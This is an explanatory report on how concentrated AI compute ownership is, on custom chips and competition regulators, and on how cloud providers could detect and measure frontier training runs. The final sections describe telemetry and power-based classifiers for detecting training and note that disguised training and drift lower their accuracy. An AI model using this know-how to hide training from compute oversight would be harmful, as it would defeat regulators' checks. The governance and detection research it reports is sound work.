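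Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800 points. Chip ownership, at around 1,200, would be moderately concentrated. The agencies also presume that a merger substantially lessens competition if it adds more than 100 points and takes the index above 1,800. A merger between Google and Microsoft would meet both conditions, because it would add 850 points (2 × 25 × 17) and take the index to around 2,050.

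The comparison is only an analogy, because the owners of AI chips are not a market in the legal sense. In competition law, a market consists of products that customers would accept as substitutes. The usual test is whether a company that controlled all of those products could profitably raise the price by a small amount, often 5%, or would lose too many customers to other products. In 2025, Meta had about 12% of the world's AI compute but no cloud business, so developers could not rent chips from it.

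A court might instead define the market as the rental of large AI clusters, or of Nvidia GPUs by the hour, and each market would have different sellers and shares. Google rents out much less compute than it owns. About half of its AI compute served its cloud business in 2025, and Epoch AI guesses that about a third of that half ran Google's own models. This leaves roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents for other companies' work, or 7% of the compute running worldwide. Google's share of the rental market would be higher than 7%, because that market excludes chips that companies keep for themselves. Only a few companies could supply the very largest clusters, so the index for that market could be well above 1,200.

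### How much the frontier developers use

The companies that own the most chips are often not the ones that use them. Amazon owns the Trainium chips at New Carlisle, but Anthropic uses them. Microsoft rents some capacity from smaller cloud companies and resells it to its own customers.

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimated the compute of the five developers that probably had the most. The estimates include compute for research, training and inference. The last column divides each median estimate by the 16 million H100-equivalents that were running, assuming installation takes three months.

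| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
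| Total | 6.13 million | | 38% |

The estimate for OpenAI is one of the best because the company disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into chips, using Nvidia's sales to infer which chip models OpenAI probably had and server specifications to find how much power each one needs. This gives about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or about 1.7 million in total. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got a similar figure, 1.64 million.

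Anthropic had made no such disclosure, so Epoch AI started from a leaked OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. Because a competitor's estimate is weaker evidence, Epoch AI widened the interval. It also assumed that about half the power went to Trainium2, which delivers less computing power per megawatt than Anthropic's other chips.

It is hard to tell how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to frontier AI, because neither company publishes a breakdown. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were running and that DeepMind used 46% of those, though DeepMind's share could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Epoch AI also estimates that Meta's frontier lab got about half of Meta's running compute, a figure it calls "pretty rough". Much of the rest went to choosing posts and advertisements for users.

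If installation takes six months instead of three, only 12 million H100-equivalents would have been running, and the five developers' share rises to about 47%, even after accounting for Google's and Meta's labs having fewer chips. These developers would still have used less than half of the world's compute, but "well under half" is true only if installation is fairly quick. Including the chips that cloud companies use to sell access to OpenAI's models would add a few percentage points.

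Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the rest. It likely includes compute for smaller developers of language models, companies that run openly available models, and systems that recommend content, generate images and video, control robots or do biological research.

The leading developers' share is probably growing. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world total tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together began with 20% of the world total and kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and around 80% after five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, since nobody knows whether chip production can support such growth. Anthropic's spending fits the pattern so far, with a larger compute bill in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half of the year.

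### Who can train at the frontier

Frontier training needs a very large number of connected chips for weeks or months, so the size of a company's largest cluster matters more than its share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data center rose from 80,000 H100-equivalents at a Google site in August 2024 to 300,000 at New Carlisle by June 2025, and it has doubled about every seven months. SpaceXAI planned to expand Colossus 2, the largest site in November 2026, to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

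A developer does not need the world's largest cluster to train a frontier model, but a much smaller one soon becomes too slow. At 40% utilization, Project Rainier's original half a million chips would take about 15 days to complete a run of 3.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOPs. A company with 20,000 H100-equivalents would need eight months for the same run, and by then the size of the world's largest cluster would have more than doubled.

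If a thousand companies each owned 20,000 H100-equivalents, together they would own as much compute as the whole world did at the end of 2025, and the concentration index would be only 10. But none of them could train a frontier model alone fast enough to compete. The 30% of compute outside the five hyperscalers is partly like this, because it is spread over dozens of cloud companies and many other owners.

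A large owner may also be unable to train on its own chips because it has rented them out. Oracle uses its AI chips mainly to supply other companies, and SpaceXAI rented all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have their own AI labs, but Epoch AI considers those labs much less advanced than Google's and Meta's. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost no chips, and their ability to train frontier models depends on keeping access to a few very large clusters.

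There is no sharp minimum amount of compute that a developer needs to compete at the frontier. OpenAI used only about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, and its largest training runs took a fraction of that half. DeepSeek and other developers of openly available models have come fairly close to the leaders in model quality. Chinese companies own little compute by comparison, but better training methods can make up for some of the difference.

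### The suppliers behind the chips

Chip production is much more concentrated than chip ownership. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). A market with one supplier would score 10,000 on the concentration index. High-bandwidth memory has three main suppliers, and a market with three suppliers scores at least 3,333.

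Advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory may be scarcer than the processors themselves. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, mainly with a process called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of the most advanced processor manufacturing, which also serves phones, computers and many other products.

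AI companies can get more processors made by outbidding phone makers for space at TSMC. But almost nobody outside AI buys the packaging and memory that AI chips need, so the total supply of these chips can grow only as fast as manufacturers add capacity for both. A serious disruption in Taiwan would leave existing data centers running but would stop nearly every company's expansion at once.

Memory is also a major obstacle for China's chip industry. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without access to foreign memory, that figure could fall to around 1% by 2028.

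### Where the chips are

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. It can estimate this from customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan. The US share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful models, partly because of US export controls.

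China's shortage of computing power is even clearer at its largest sites. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

China's 10% share by location is about twice the share that Chinese companies own, according to Epoch AI. Smuggling may explain much of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world total. Trade records suggest that some of these chips went through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of those exports. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, which neither figure for China includes.

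The remaining 18% of compute is in other countries. Some of it is what Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", computing capacity that governments outside the US promote in their national interest. Sales for sovereign AI made up about 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025, and much of the demand came from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Companies rather than governments own most of these chips.

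US companies also own many data centers abroad. The five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI together owned about 78% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, compared with the 72% located in the United States, although the two estimates use different methods and dates. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) explains that a government's options depend partly on whether a company has its headquarters in the country or only operates there, and that neither connection guarantees control. If Amazon builds a data center in Europe, the host country can regulate the site and its power supply, while the United States has legal authority over Amazon.

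## Do in-house chips loosen the concentration or tighten it?

In-house chips have weakened Nvidia's hold on the supply of accelerators, but they have not yet spread computing power to many more owners. Google began selling TPUs outright in 2026 but still keeps most of them for itself and its cloud customers. Amazon plans to sell Trainium systems from late 2027. Competition authorities in the UK and the European Union have acted against barriers to leaving a cloud provider, but their measures do little to reduce dependence on a particular chip.

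### The case that they loosen it

Without custom chips, Nvidia would supply nearly everyone. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up almost a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although neither company was selling chips yet.

Competition from these chips can also help customers who never use them. For example, after Google's strong benchmark result, Nvidia rushed out software improvements that can make existing GPUs faster.

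Google also appears willing to sell at a much lower margin than Nvidia. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* cites an August 2026 estimate by the bank Morgan Stanley that Google will earn a 30% gross margin on TPU systems. Nvidia's has been 70% to 75% in recent years. At 30%, a seller charges $1.43 for every dollar of cost, and at 75% it charges $4. The real gap is smaller because Google's costs include the profit of its design partner, Broadcom.

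Combining chip design and cloud services in one company can itself lower prices. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, its designer sells it to a cloud company for $30,000, and the cloud company collects $40,000 in rent for it. Ignoring other costs, the designer makes a profit of $20,000 and the cloud company $10,000. A cloud company with its own chip could charge $35,000, saving the customer $5,000, and still make $25,000. This avoids what economists call double marginalization, in which two companies each add a markup to the same product.

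The company will cut its price only if the lower price brings in enough extra business to make up for the cut. During a shortage it has no extra chips to rent out, so it can charge the full $40,000 and keep the difference.

### The case that they tighten it

A developer that writes its software for Nvidia's GPUs depends on Nvidia, but it can rent the same GPUs from dozens of cloud companies. A developer that tunes its software for Trainium needs Amazon for the chip, the compiler and the data center. If Amazon raises its rental prices, the developer cannot run its Trainium code on a cheaper cloud. TPU users were in the same position with Google until 2026.

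Google and Amazon could also favor their own AI models over those of their chip customers when they allocate or price chips. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the company's first priority is "allocating what we need to compete at the frontier". Companies ordinarily put their own needs first when allocating their own chips, and Google has still agreed to supply Anthropic on a huge scale. But TPU buyers have to plan for the possibility that Google will need the chips for Gemini.

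Whether it pays to refuse a competitor depends on where the competitor's customers would go. Competition economists often compare two amounts:

gain from refusing = D × M

loss from refusing = R

R is the profit from renting chips to the competitor, M is the profit the cloud company would make if all the competitor's affected customers switched to its own model, and D is the share of those customers who would switch. If R is $40 million and M is $100 million, refusing to rent the chips is more profitable only if D is above 40%.

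If the competitor can quickly move its work to Trainium or Nvidia chips, its customers have little reason to leave, so D is close to zero and Google only loses a cloud customer by refusing. In a shortage, the competitor may find no other chips, and Google can profitably use the ones it withheld, so refusing costs Google much less than R. Google's stake in Anthropic also gives it a reason not to refuse Anthropic chips. The more easily developers can move between chips, the weaker the argument that custom chips tighten the concentration.

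Neither Google nor Amazon is known to have withheld chips from a developer to help its own models, but there is a close parallel in software. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google far more for some of its key business software than it charges customers of its own cloud, Azure. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) says this makes the software more expensive to use on competing clouds. A company can therefore put competitors that need its products at a disadvantage without refusing to sell to them.

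### From renting to selling

Merchant sales, in which a cloud provider sells its chips outright, could let customers use those chips without renting the provider's cloud. Google has gone furthest in selling its chips this way.

| Route | Confirmed by the companies | Only reported or estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Google to customers' own data centers | First deliveries and a small amount of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic is a buyer; sales reach 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 |
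| Google through Crux AI | $16.8 billion contract; Google owns a minority stake | Blackstone is probably the other partner |
| Google through Oracle | Oracle will start installing TPUs in 2027 | Oracle will also offer chips from Cerebras and OpenAI |
| Amazon to customers' own data centers | Sales planned for late 2027 | Complete systems come first; sales of Graviton processors could follow |

Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, announced the first deliveries in July without naming the customers, according to Ghoshal. She expected more of the revenue to come in 2027. By the third quarter, TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth, as Haranas (2026) reports in *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion that quarter, but its chief executive, Thomas Kurian,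 said the vast majority came from its ordinary cloud platform.

Morgan Stanley forecasts TPU system sales of 0.3 gigawatts in late 2026, 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. It values those sales at $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, or about $26 billion per gigawatt. These are only forecasts, and Google has just started selling TPU systems.

The Crux AI contract is firmer evidence. It makes up 3% of the $567.7 billion backlog of signed business in Alphabet's quarterly filing, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Crux is probably the joint venture with the investment firm Blackstone that IEEE ComSoc lists among Google's sales routes. A customer that rents TPUs from Crux does not have to use Google's cloud, but Google still owns part of Crux.

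According to the filing, Google has also provided $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data center buildings and power equipment, under which it may have to pay if a tenant cannot. Some of these sites may not use TPUs. Such guarantees can help smaller companies get loans for data centers they could not otherwise afford. They can also leave a seemingly independent company reliant on Google's credit as well as its chips.

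Oracle is the first hyperscaler that Google has agreed to supply. *Oracle brings Google’s TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Oracle plans to begin installing the chips in 2027 and add more over time. Google's links will connect the TPUs to one another, and Oracle's network will connect them to the rest of the data center. If Oracle also offers chips from Cerebras and OpenAI, as CNBC reported, its customers could compare several alternatives to Nvidia under one contract. The same TPU software would also run in two competing clouds, so a Google customer could threaten to move to Oracle without having to rewrite its code.

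Amazon's plan is less advanced. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has confirmed that Trainium will be available outside AWS late in 2027, but EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026) notes that Amazon has disclosed no prices, customers, specifications or exact date. Its engineers are testing Trainium in data centers that AWS did not build and with different networking equipment, according to TechSpot. Jassy has called the planned sales a multibillion-dollar business. His larger figure, $50 billion a year, is what he estimates Amazon's chip business would earn if it sold all its chips, including to AWS, so it is a poor guide to how many chips outsiders will get.

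A company that buys TPUs outright becomes more independent of Google, because it can choose its own building, power supplier and network, and Google cannot raise its rent on the chips. But it still depends on Google for software updates, repairs and the next generation of TPUs. Kurian said that Google sells "much more than just a chip", since a TPU system includes the compilers, system software and optical network. A TPU owner is thus in much the same position as the owner of an Nvidia system, and in a better one than a customer who can use TPUs only in Google's cloud.

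Google, Amazon and Nvidia compete for the same limited manufacturing capacity. If packaging capacity is fully booked, another TPU for an outside buyer means one fewer TPU for Google or one fewer chip for another designer's customers. Sales to outside buyers therefore change who gets chips before they increase the total supply. Pichai said Google would expand TPU sales as supply and the needs of its own frontier models allow.

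### What the competition authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. Its January 2025 staff report covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights, and that the developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services.

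According to FTC staff, the partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other companies to get, make switching providers more difficult, and give cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors lack. Custom chips could make switching even harder, because a developer that leaves must also adapt its software to different chips.

The FTC's completed study did not find that anyone had broken the law, and it imposed no duties. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman a few days later, dissented from part of the report. Microsoft responded that its partnership had helped create one of the world's most successful AI startups. The contracts have changed a great deal since the report. OpenAI now rents from several cloud companies, and Anthropic has much larger obligations to all three of its main cloud providers.

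The UK investigation examined cloud services in general. The CMA began it in October 2023 and published its final decision on July 31, 2025. The CMA found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power, each with up to 40% of UK customers' spending on cloud services. At 40% each, the two companies alone would add 3,200 points to the concentration index, far above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. The CMA blamed technical barriers, the egress fees customers pay to move data out of a cloud, and Microsoft's software licensing.

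The investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. BTW Media's *CMA pushes SMS status for AWS and Microsoft in UK cloud probe* quotes both companies' complaint that the CMA had disregarded "clear evidence of robust competition".

In March 2026, the CMA accepted voluntary steps instead. AWS and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for UK customers who switch, and to reduce them for customers who use several clouds. They also agreed to connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's. In October, the CMA found that the two companies had made switching easier but still had more to do, for example on managing user logins across clouds. *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AWS welcomed the update and that the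 next one is due in spring 2027.

The CMA may still open a full investigation into strategic market status in cloud services, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). It is handling Microsoft's licensing in a separate case on business software, with a final decision due by February 13, 2027. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft rejects the CMA's proposed findings in that case and says its products are open to competitors.

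Egress fees matter little to a large AI developer. At AWS's usual list prices of 5 to 9 cents a gigabyte, moving a large model's 20-terabyte saved training state would cost less than $2,000. Even moving 10 petabytes would cost around $500,000 at the lower price, which is small compared with a frontier developer's compute bill. Hogg and Bulla (2026), in *Cloud Needs More than Fee Waivers to Be Competitive*, call removing these fees "benignly unproductive" even for the cloud market as a whole, and argue that lawmakers should address how hyperscalers bundle their products. The steps on compatibility would help AI developers more, but none of them makes Trainium code run on another chip.

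The EU has gone further than the UK. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission designated AWS and Azure as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, a law that places special duties on the largest digital platforms. They are the first cloud services the law covers. The Commission opened the investigations on November 18, 2025, and sent both companies its preliminary findings on June 25, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Amazon and Microsoft face new EU rules over cloud dependency concerns* (2026).

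The Commission normally designates a service if it passes certain size thresholds, including 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, explains that cloud companies had avoided designation because they mainly sell to businesses, which makes individual users hard to count. The Commission used its power to designate them anyway. It found that proprietary technical features made it hard for customers to leave and that heavy investment in AI was strengthening the two companies' positions.

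AWS and Azure now have six months, until early June 2027, to comply or risk fines of up to 10% of their parent companies' worldwide revenue. They must let users switch between software services offered through their clouds and give users continuous access to their data in a portable form. When the investigations began, AWS and Microsoft both said the cloud market was highly competitive. AWS added that designation could hold back innovation and raise costs for European companies, while Microsoft said it would cooperate.

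Kirkwood points out that few of the law's duties were written with cloud services in mind. A third Commission investigation is examining whether the law can deal with unfair practices in this market, and the Commission originally aimed to finish it in about 18 months, or around May 2027. The designations do not cover Google Cloud, although Google is the cloud company furthest along in selling its own AI chips. They probably do not cover Amazon's planned Trainium sales either, since a chip in a customer's own building is not a cloud service.

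### Prices, switching and sales to other companies

Rental prices would show whether customers share in the savings. In the AgentX test, Trainium3 did about as much work as a GB300, which costs its owner an estimated $1.26 an hour more. If a GB300 rented for $4.00 an hour and a Trainium3 for $3.80, customers would get 20 cents of the $1.26, or 16%. If the Trainium3 rented for $3.00, they would get $1.00, or 79%.

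One low price proves little, because a cloud company may discount to attract customers and raise its price once they have adapted their software. Prices in a shortage are also hard to interpret, since even a company with many competitors can charge a lot when everyone is sold out. Prices will be a better test when supply catches up. If custom chips loosen the concentration, rental prices should then fall toward cost, and Nvidia should have to accept lower margins.

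A developer's ability to switch chips or clouds is harder to measure than the number of kinds of chips it uses. A company might run small jobs on TPUs, Trainium and GPUs and still be unable to move its largest training run. Useful data would include how much of its work a developer moved to another kind of chip or another cloud in a year, how long that took, and what it did after a supplier raised prices or delivered late. Minimum-spending contracts complicate such data, because they may keep a developer with a supplier even though its software could run elsewhere.

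AI coding agents may reduce the cost of switching, as the CMA expects. The CMA gave cloud developers until December 3, 2026, to answer a questionnaire on how easily they can switch, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. CMA Seeks Evidence on Cloud Developers’ IAM and Kubernetes Use* (2026). Similar questions about chips would be more useful for AI developers. Authorities could also compare how long outside customers and the cloud companies' own model teams wait for new chips. Only the companies have those records, but the FTC's study showed that an authority can order them to hand over confidential information.

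Sales to companies other than hyperscalers would show whether ownership is spreading. Oracle's TPUs will not count, because Oracle is a hyperscaler. If two percentage points of the world's AI compute moved from Google to Oracle, the concentration index would fall by 72 points, but the five hyperscalers' combined share would stay at about 71%. If that compute went to a hundred small owners instead, the index would fall by about 96 points and the combined share would drop to about 69%.

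Merchant TPUs are unlikely to change that share much by the end of 2027. At the 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt that Epoch AI used for OpenAI's 2025 fleet, Morgan Stanley's 3.2 gigawatts would equal about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. If annual additions of AI compute keep growing 2.5-fold each year, buyers will add about 80 million H100-equivalents in 2027, and Google's sales would make up around 3.5% of that total. If newer TPUs deliver three times as much computing power per megawatt, the figure rises to about 10%. Many of these chips may also go to Anthropic, directly or through companies that lease to it. That would give one of Google's largest customers more control over its hardware without adding a new frontier developer.

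## What can a cloud provider see of the training it hosts?

A cloud provider knows who rents its AI chips, how many they rent and for how long, and it can measure how hard the chips are working. That is probably enough to tell a large training run from ordinary inference and to estimate the most computation the run could have used. The provider cannot tell which model a customer is training, or on what data, without looking at the customer's code or files. The best tests of these methods, from 2026, used either simulated data or one to eight Nvidia GPUs, so it is unclear how well the methods would work on a frontier cluster of Trainium chips or TPUs.

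### Why compute is a point of oversight

A government that wants to know who is building the most capable AI models could monitor researchers, algorithms, data or computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) argues for monitoring computing power. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) summarizes its argument that AI hardware is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that few companies supply it.

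A frontier cluster is detectable because it fills large buildings and can draw hundreds of megawatts. Whoever controls the building can refuse to let someone use the chips, whereas nobody can recall every copy of an algorithm or dataset. Compute is also easy to measure in chips and hours, while research ideas have no comparable unit. Because TSMC makes nearly all AI chips and only a few companies rent out the largest clusters, a government would have to deal with only a handful of firms.

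Compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods let developers get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses more of the models that worry regulators. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even perfect proof that a training run stayed below a set number of operations would not show that the number was the right limit.

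### From customer checks to a regulatory role

Know-your-customer rules require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government apply the same idea to companies that rent out AI chips. Export controls at the time restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet.

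Under the proposal, the duties would apply only to customers who use more than a set amount of compute, a threshold the government would review regularly as training methods improve. Providers would check those customers' identities, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile. The Department of Commerce would build up the staff to run the scheme, and the United States would encourage other countries to adopt similar rules. Egan and Heim chose to measure compute in total operations because providers already bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations. They preferred this scheme to a ban on renting to Chinese customers, which they thought would push them to other suppliers. A provider can also end a rental at any time, but a government cannot take back an exported chip.

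Heim and colleagues proposed a larger role for providers, as intermediaries between AI developers and the government. They compared providers to airlines, which keep passenger records, check identities and can refuse to let someone board.

| Role | What the provider would do | Feasibility in 2024, according to Heim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against state-backed hackers |
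| Record keeper | Keep data on customers and their use of chips | Highly feasible, since providers already do it for billing |
| Verifier | Check who a customer is, what kind of work it runs and how much compute it uses | Probably feasible for large jobs |
| Enforcer | Limit or end access for a customer that breaks the rules | Feasible for a whole account, but not for a single model |

A provider would first list the few cluster types it offers that could train a frontier model. It would then record known training and inference jobs on each type and use those records to build a classifier. A customer who asked for such a cluster would have to prove its identity and declare what it planned to run. The provider would compare the declaration with the classifier's results and investigate any mismatch. Most records would stay with the provider, which would hand them over only when the law required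 it.

The scheme also covers companies that use their own data centers. Otherwise Google could avoid it by training Gemini on its own TPUs. But these companies would keep the records of their own training, so the independent check that makes an intermediary useful is missing.

Baker and colleagues have since extended these ideas to agreements between countries, where a government might help its own companies cheat. They describe six "layers" of checks that could each work separately. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices, one to copy the data that passes between chips and the other to measure physical signals such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but warned that much of the technology does not exist yet or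 has never been tested against a determined opponent.

### What a provider already records

Providers collect most of the useful data for ordinary business reasons. The table is based on a survey by Heim and colleagues, who read providers' privacy policies and interviewed six companies in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Data | What it helps to establish | Does the provider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Yes |
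| Type and number of chips, hours of use | Whether a frontier training run was possible, and its maximum size | Yes, for billing |
| Network traffic and power use of the cluster | Whether the chips work together, and on what kind of job | Yes, for maintenance |
| Chip utilization and memory traffic in each server | The kind of job and the number of operations | Some providers do |
| Code, training data and settings | Which model the customer is training, and on what | No, by design |

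A customer's identity can narrow the search more than any other item, although it doesn't directly show whether the customer is training a model. So few companies can pay for a frontier cluster that a provider can ask each one what it is doing. Amazon, for example, doesn't need a classifier to know that Anthropic trains models on its chips. Identity checks are harder when a customer hides behind other companies. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest the "enhanced due diligence" that banks use to find the real owner of a risky account.

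A cloud provider can sometimes infer what a customer is doing from the type of chip it rents. A customer that rents the decode chips in Trainium3SR is almost certainly running a finished model or generating text for reinforcement learning, because those chips have little capacity for the heavy arithmetic of training. Ordinary Trainium3 chips reveal much less, because AWS sells them for training, serving models and reinforcement learning. Billing hours have also become less informative. A customer that rents 50,000 chips for two months and then leaves has probably trained a model, but Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs until 2036 and covers both training and serving.

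Network traffic is a better clue. Chips training a model exchange large amounts of data in a regular pattern and send little to the outside world, whereas a cluster that serves users constantly receives requests and sends answers. The layout of the network is also a clue, because two groups of chips with no fast link between them are unlikely to be working on the same training run.

Training and inference also differ somewhat in how steadily they draw power. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) compares one representative day of each. Average power was 98.7% of the day's peak for training and 92.3% for inference. A busy inference service could easily average as close to its peak as training does, so the daily average is weak evidence that a customer is training a model.

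The pattern of power use within each second is more distinctive. During training, thousands of chips compute at the same time, draw less power while they exchange gradients, then compute again. An inference system keeps adding new requests and removing finished ones, so its power use varies irregularly.

None of this reveals the model's design, its training data or the results of its safety tests. A provider also cannot use it to tell a model for drug discovery from one for weapons research if both use the chips in the same way. To learn these things, the provider would need the customer's code and data, or a technical proof that the customer agreed to supply.

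### How well the tests worked

In 2024, Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that had identified AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They doubted this was good enough, because the researchers behind it had run most of the jobs themselves under controlled conditions and because a wrong report to a regulator could do real harm.

A larger test followed in June 2026, in Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. It used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs report about themselves, such as power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, taken once a second during 1,404 runs. The runs covered nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs working together. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. A classifier then labeled each 30-second stretch as training or not.

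The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It recognized 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else. On GPU models missing from its training data, it classified undisguised work with more than 99% accuracy. It was less accurate when the researchers disguised training in a way that was not in its training data.

When training is rare, even a false-alarm rate of 3.1% can make most alarms wrong. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs. The classifier would catch nearly all 20, but it would also flag about 30 of the other 980. Watching each job for longer would remove some of these errors, but not those caused by inference jobs that always look like training. Rahman and Tajdari note that whoever uses the classifier can adjust its threshold. A provider might accept a few missed runs to avoid bothering innocent customers, while an inspector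 looking for a secret project might accept more false alarms to avoid missing a run.

More detailed readings are possible, but collecting them can slow a job greatly. The same paper describes WAVE, a system that uses 24 of a GPU's internal counters to distinguish kinds of inference with 87–93% accuracy. Collecting those counters adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

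Others have measured power from outside the chip, so they don't have to rely on software the operator controls. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They recorded the chip running 17 openly available language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

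The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip adjusts the model's parameters. The chip reads and writes several stored numbers for each parameter but does little arithmetic, so its power draw drops briefly while it waits for memory. The method worked almost as well when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, but that still required about 39,000 readings a second from a probe on each chip. The largest model tested had 21 billion parameters and fit on one GPU.

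Putting one meter on a whole building would be much easier for a provider. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether such a meter could detect the rhythm of training. A single overheated chip or congested cable can slow the whole run for hours, so the rhythm drifts and is harder to detect. A simple search for a fixed frequency found 98% of the training runs when there was no drift, but only 23% with moderate drift.

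They therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a signal as its frequency changes. It found at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute period. That rate would still mean about three false alarms a day at each site, but combining the results over a whole day reduced this to roughly one in 1,000 days of observation. The meter needs to take only two readings a second, each averaged across half a second or less.

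These results come from simulated power data, and the simulation of inference rests partly on the researchers' own assumptions. The method also detects a regular schedule rather than training itself, and servers that only process prompts can produce a similar rhythm, as can a large batch of automated tests. Kimpson and colleagues could not check the simulation properly because measurements from whole data centers are proprietary. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could settle much of the uncertainty by running the method on their own power records.

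### Counting the operations

A provider that knows a customer is training may also want to know how much compute the run has used. Heim and colleagues call this compute accounting. The simplest version needs only billing data and an assumed utilization:

operations = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Suppose a customer rents 100,000 Trainium3 chips, and a regulator wants to hear about any training run of more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in a US executive order from 2023 that is no longer in force. At 2.52 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, the cluster performs:

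100,000 × (2.52 × 10<sup>15</sup>) × 0.4 ≈ 1.0 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s
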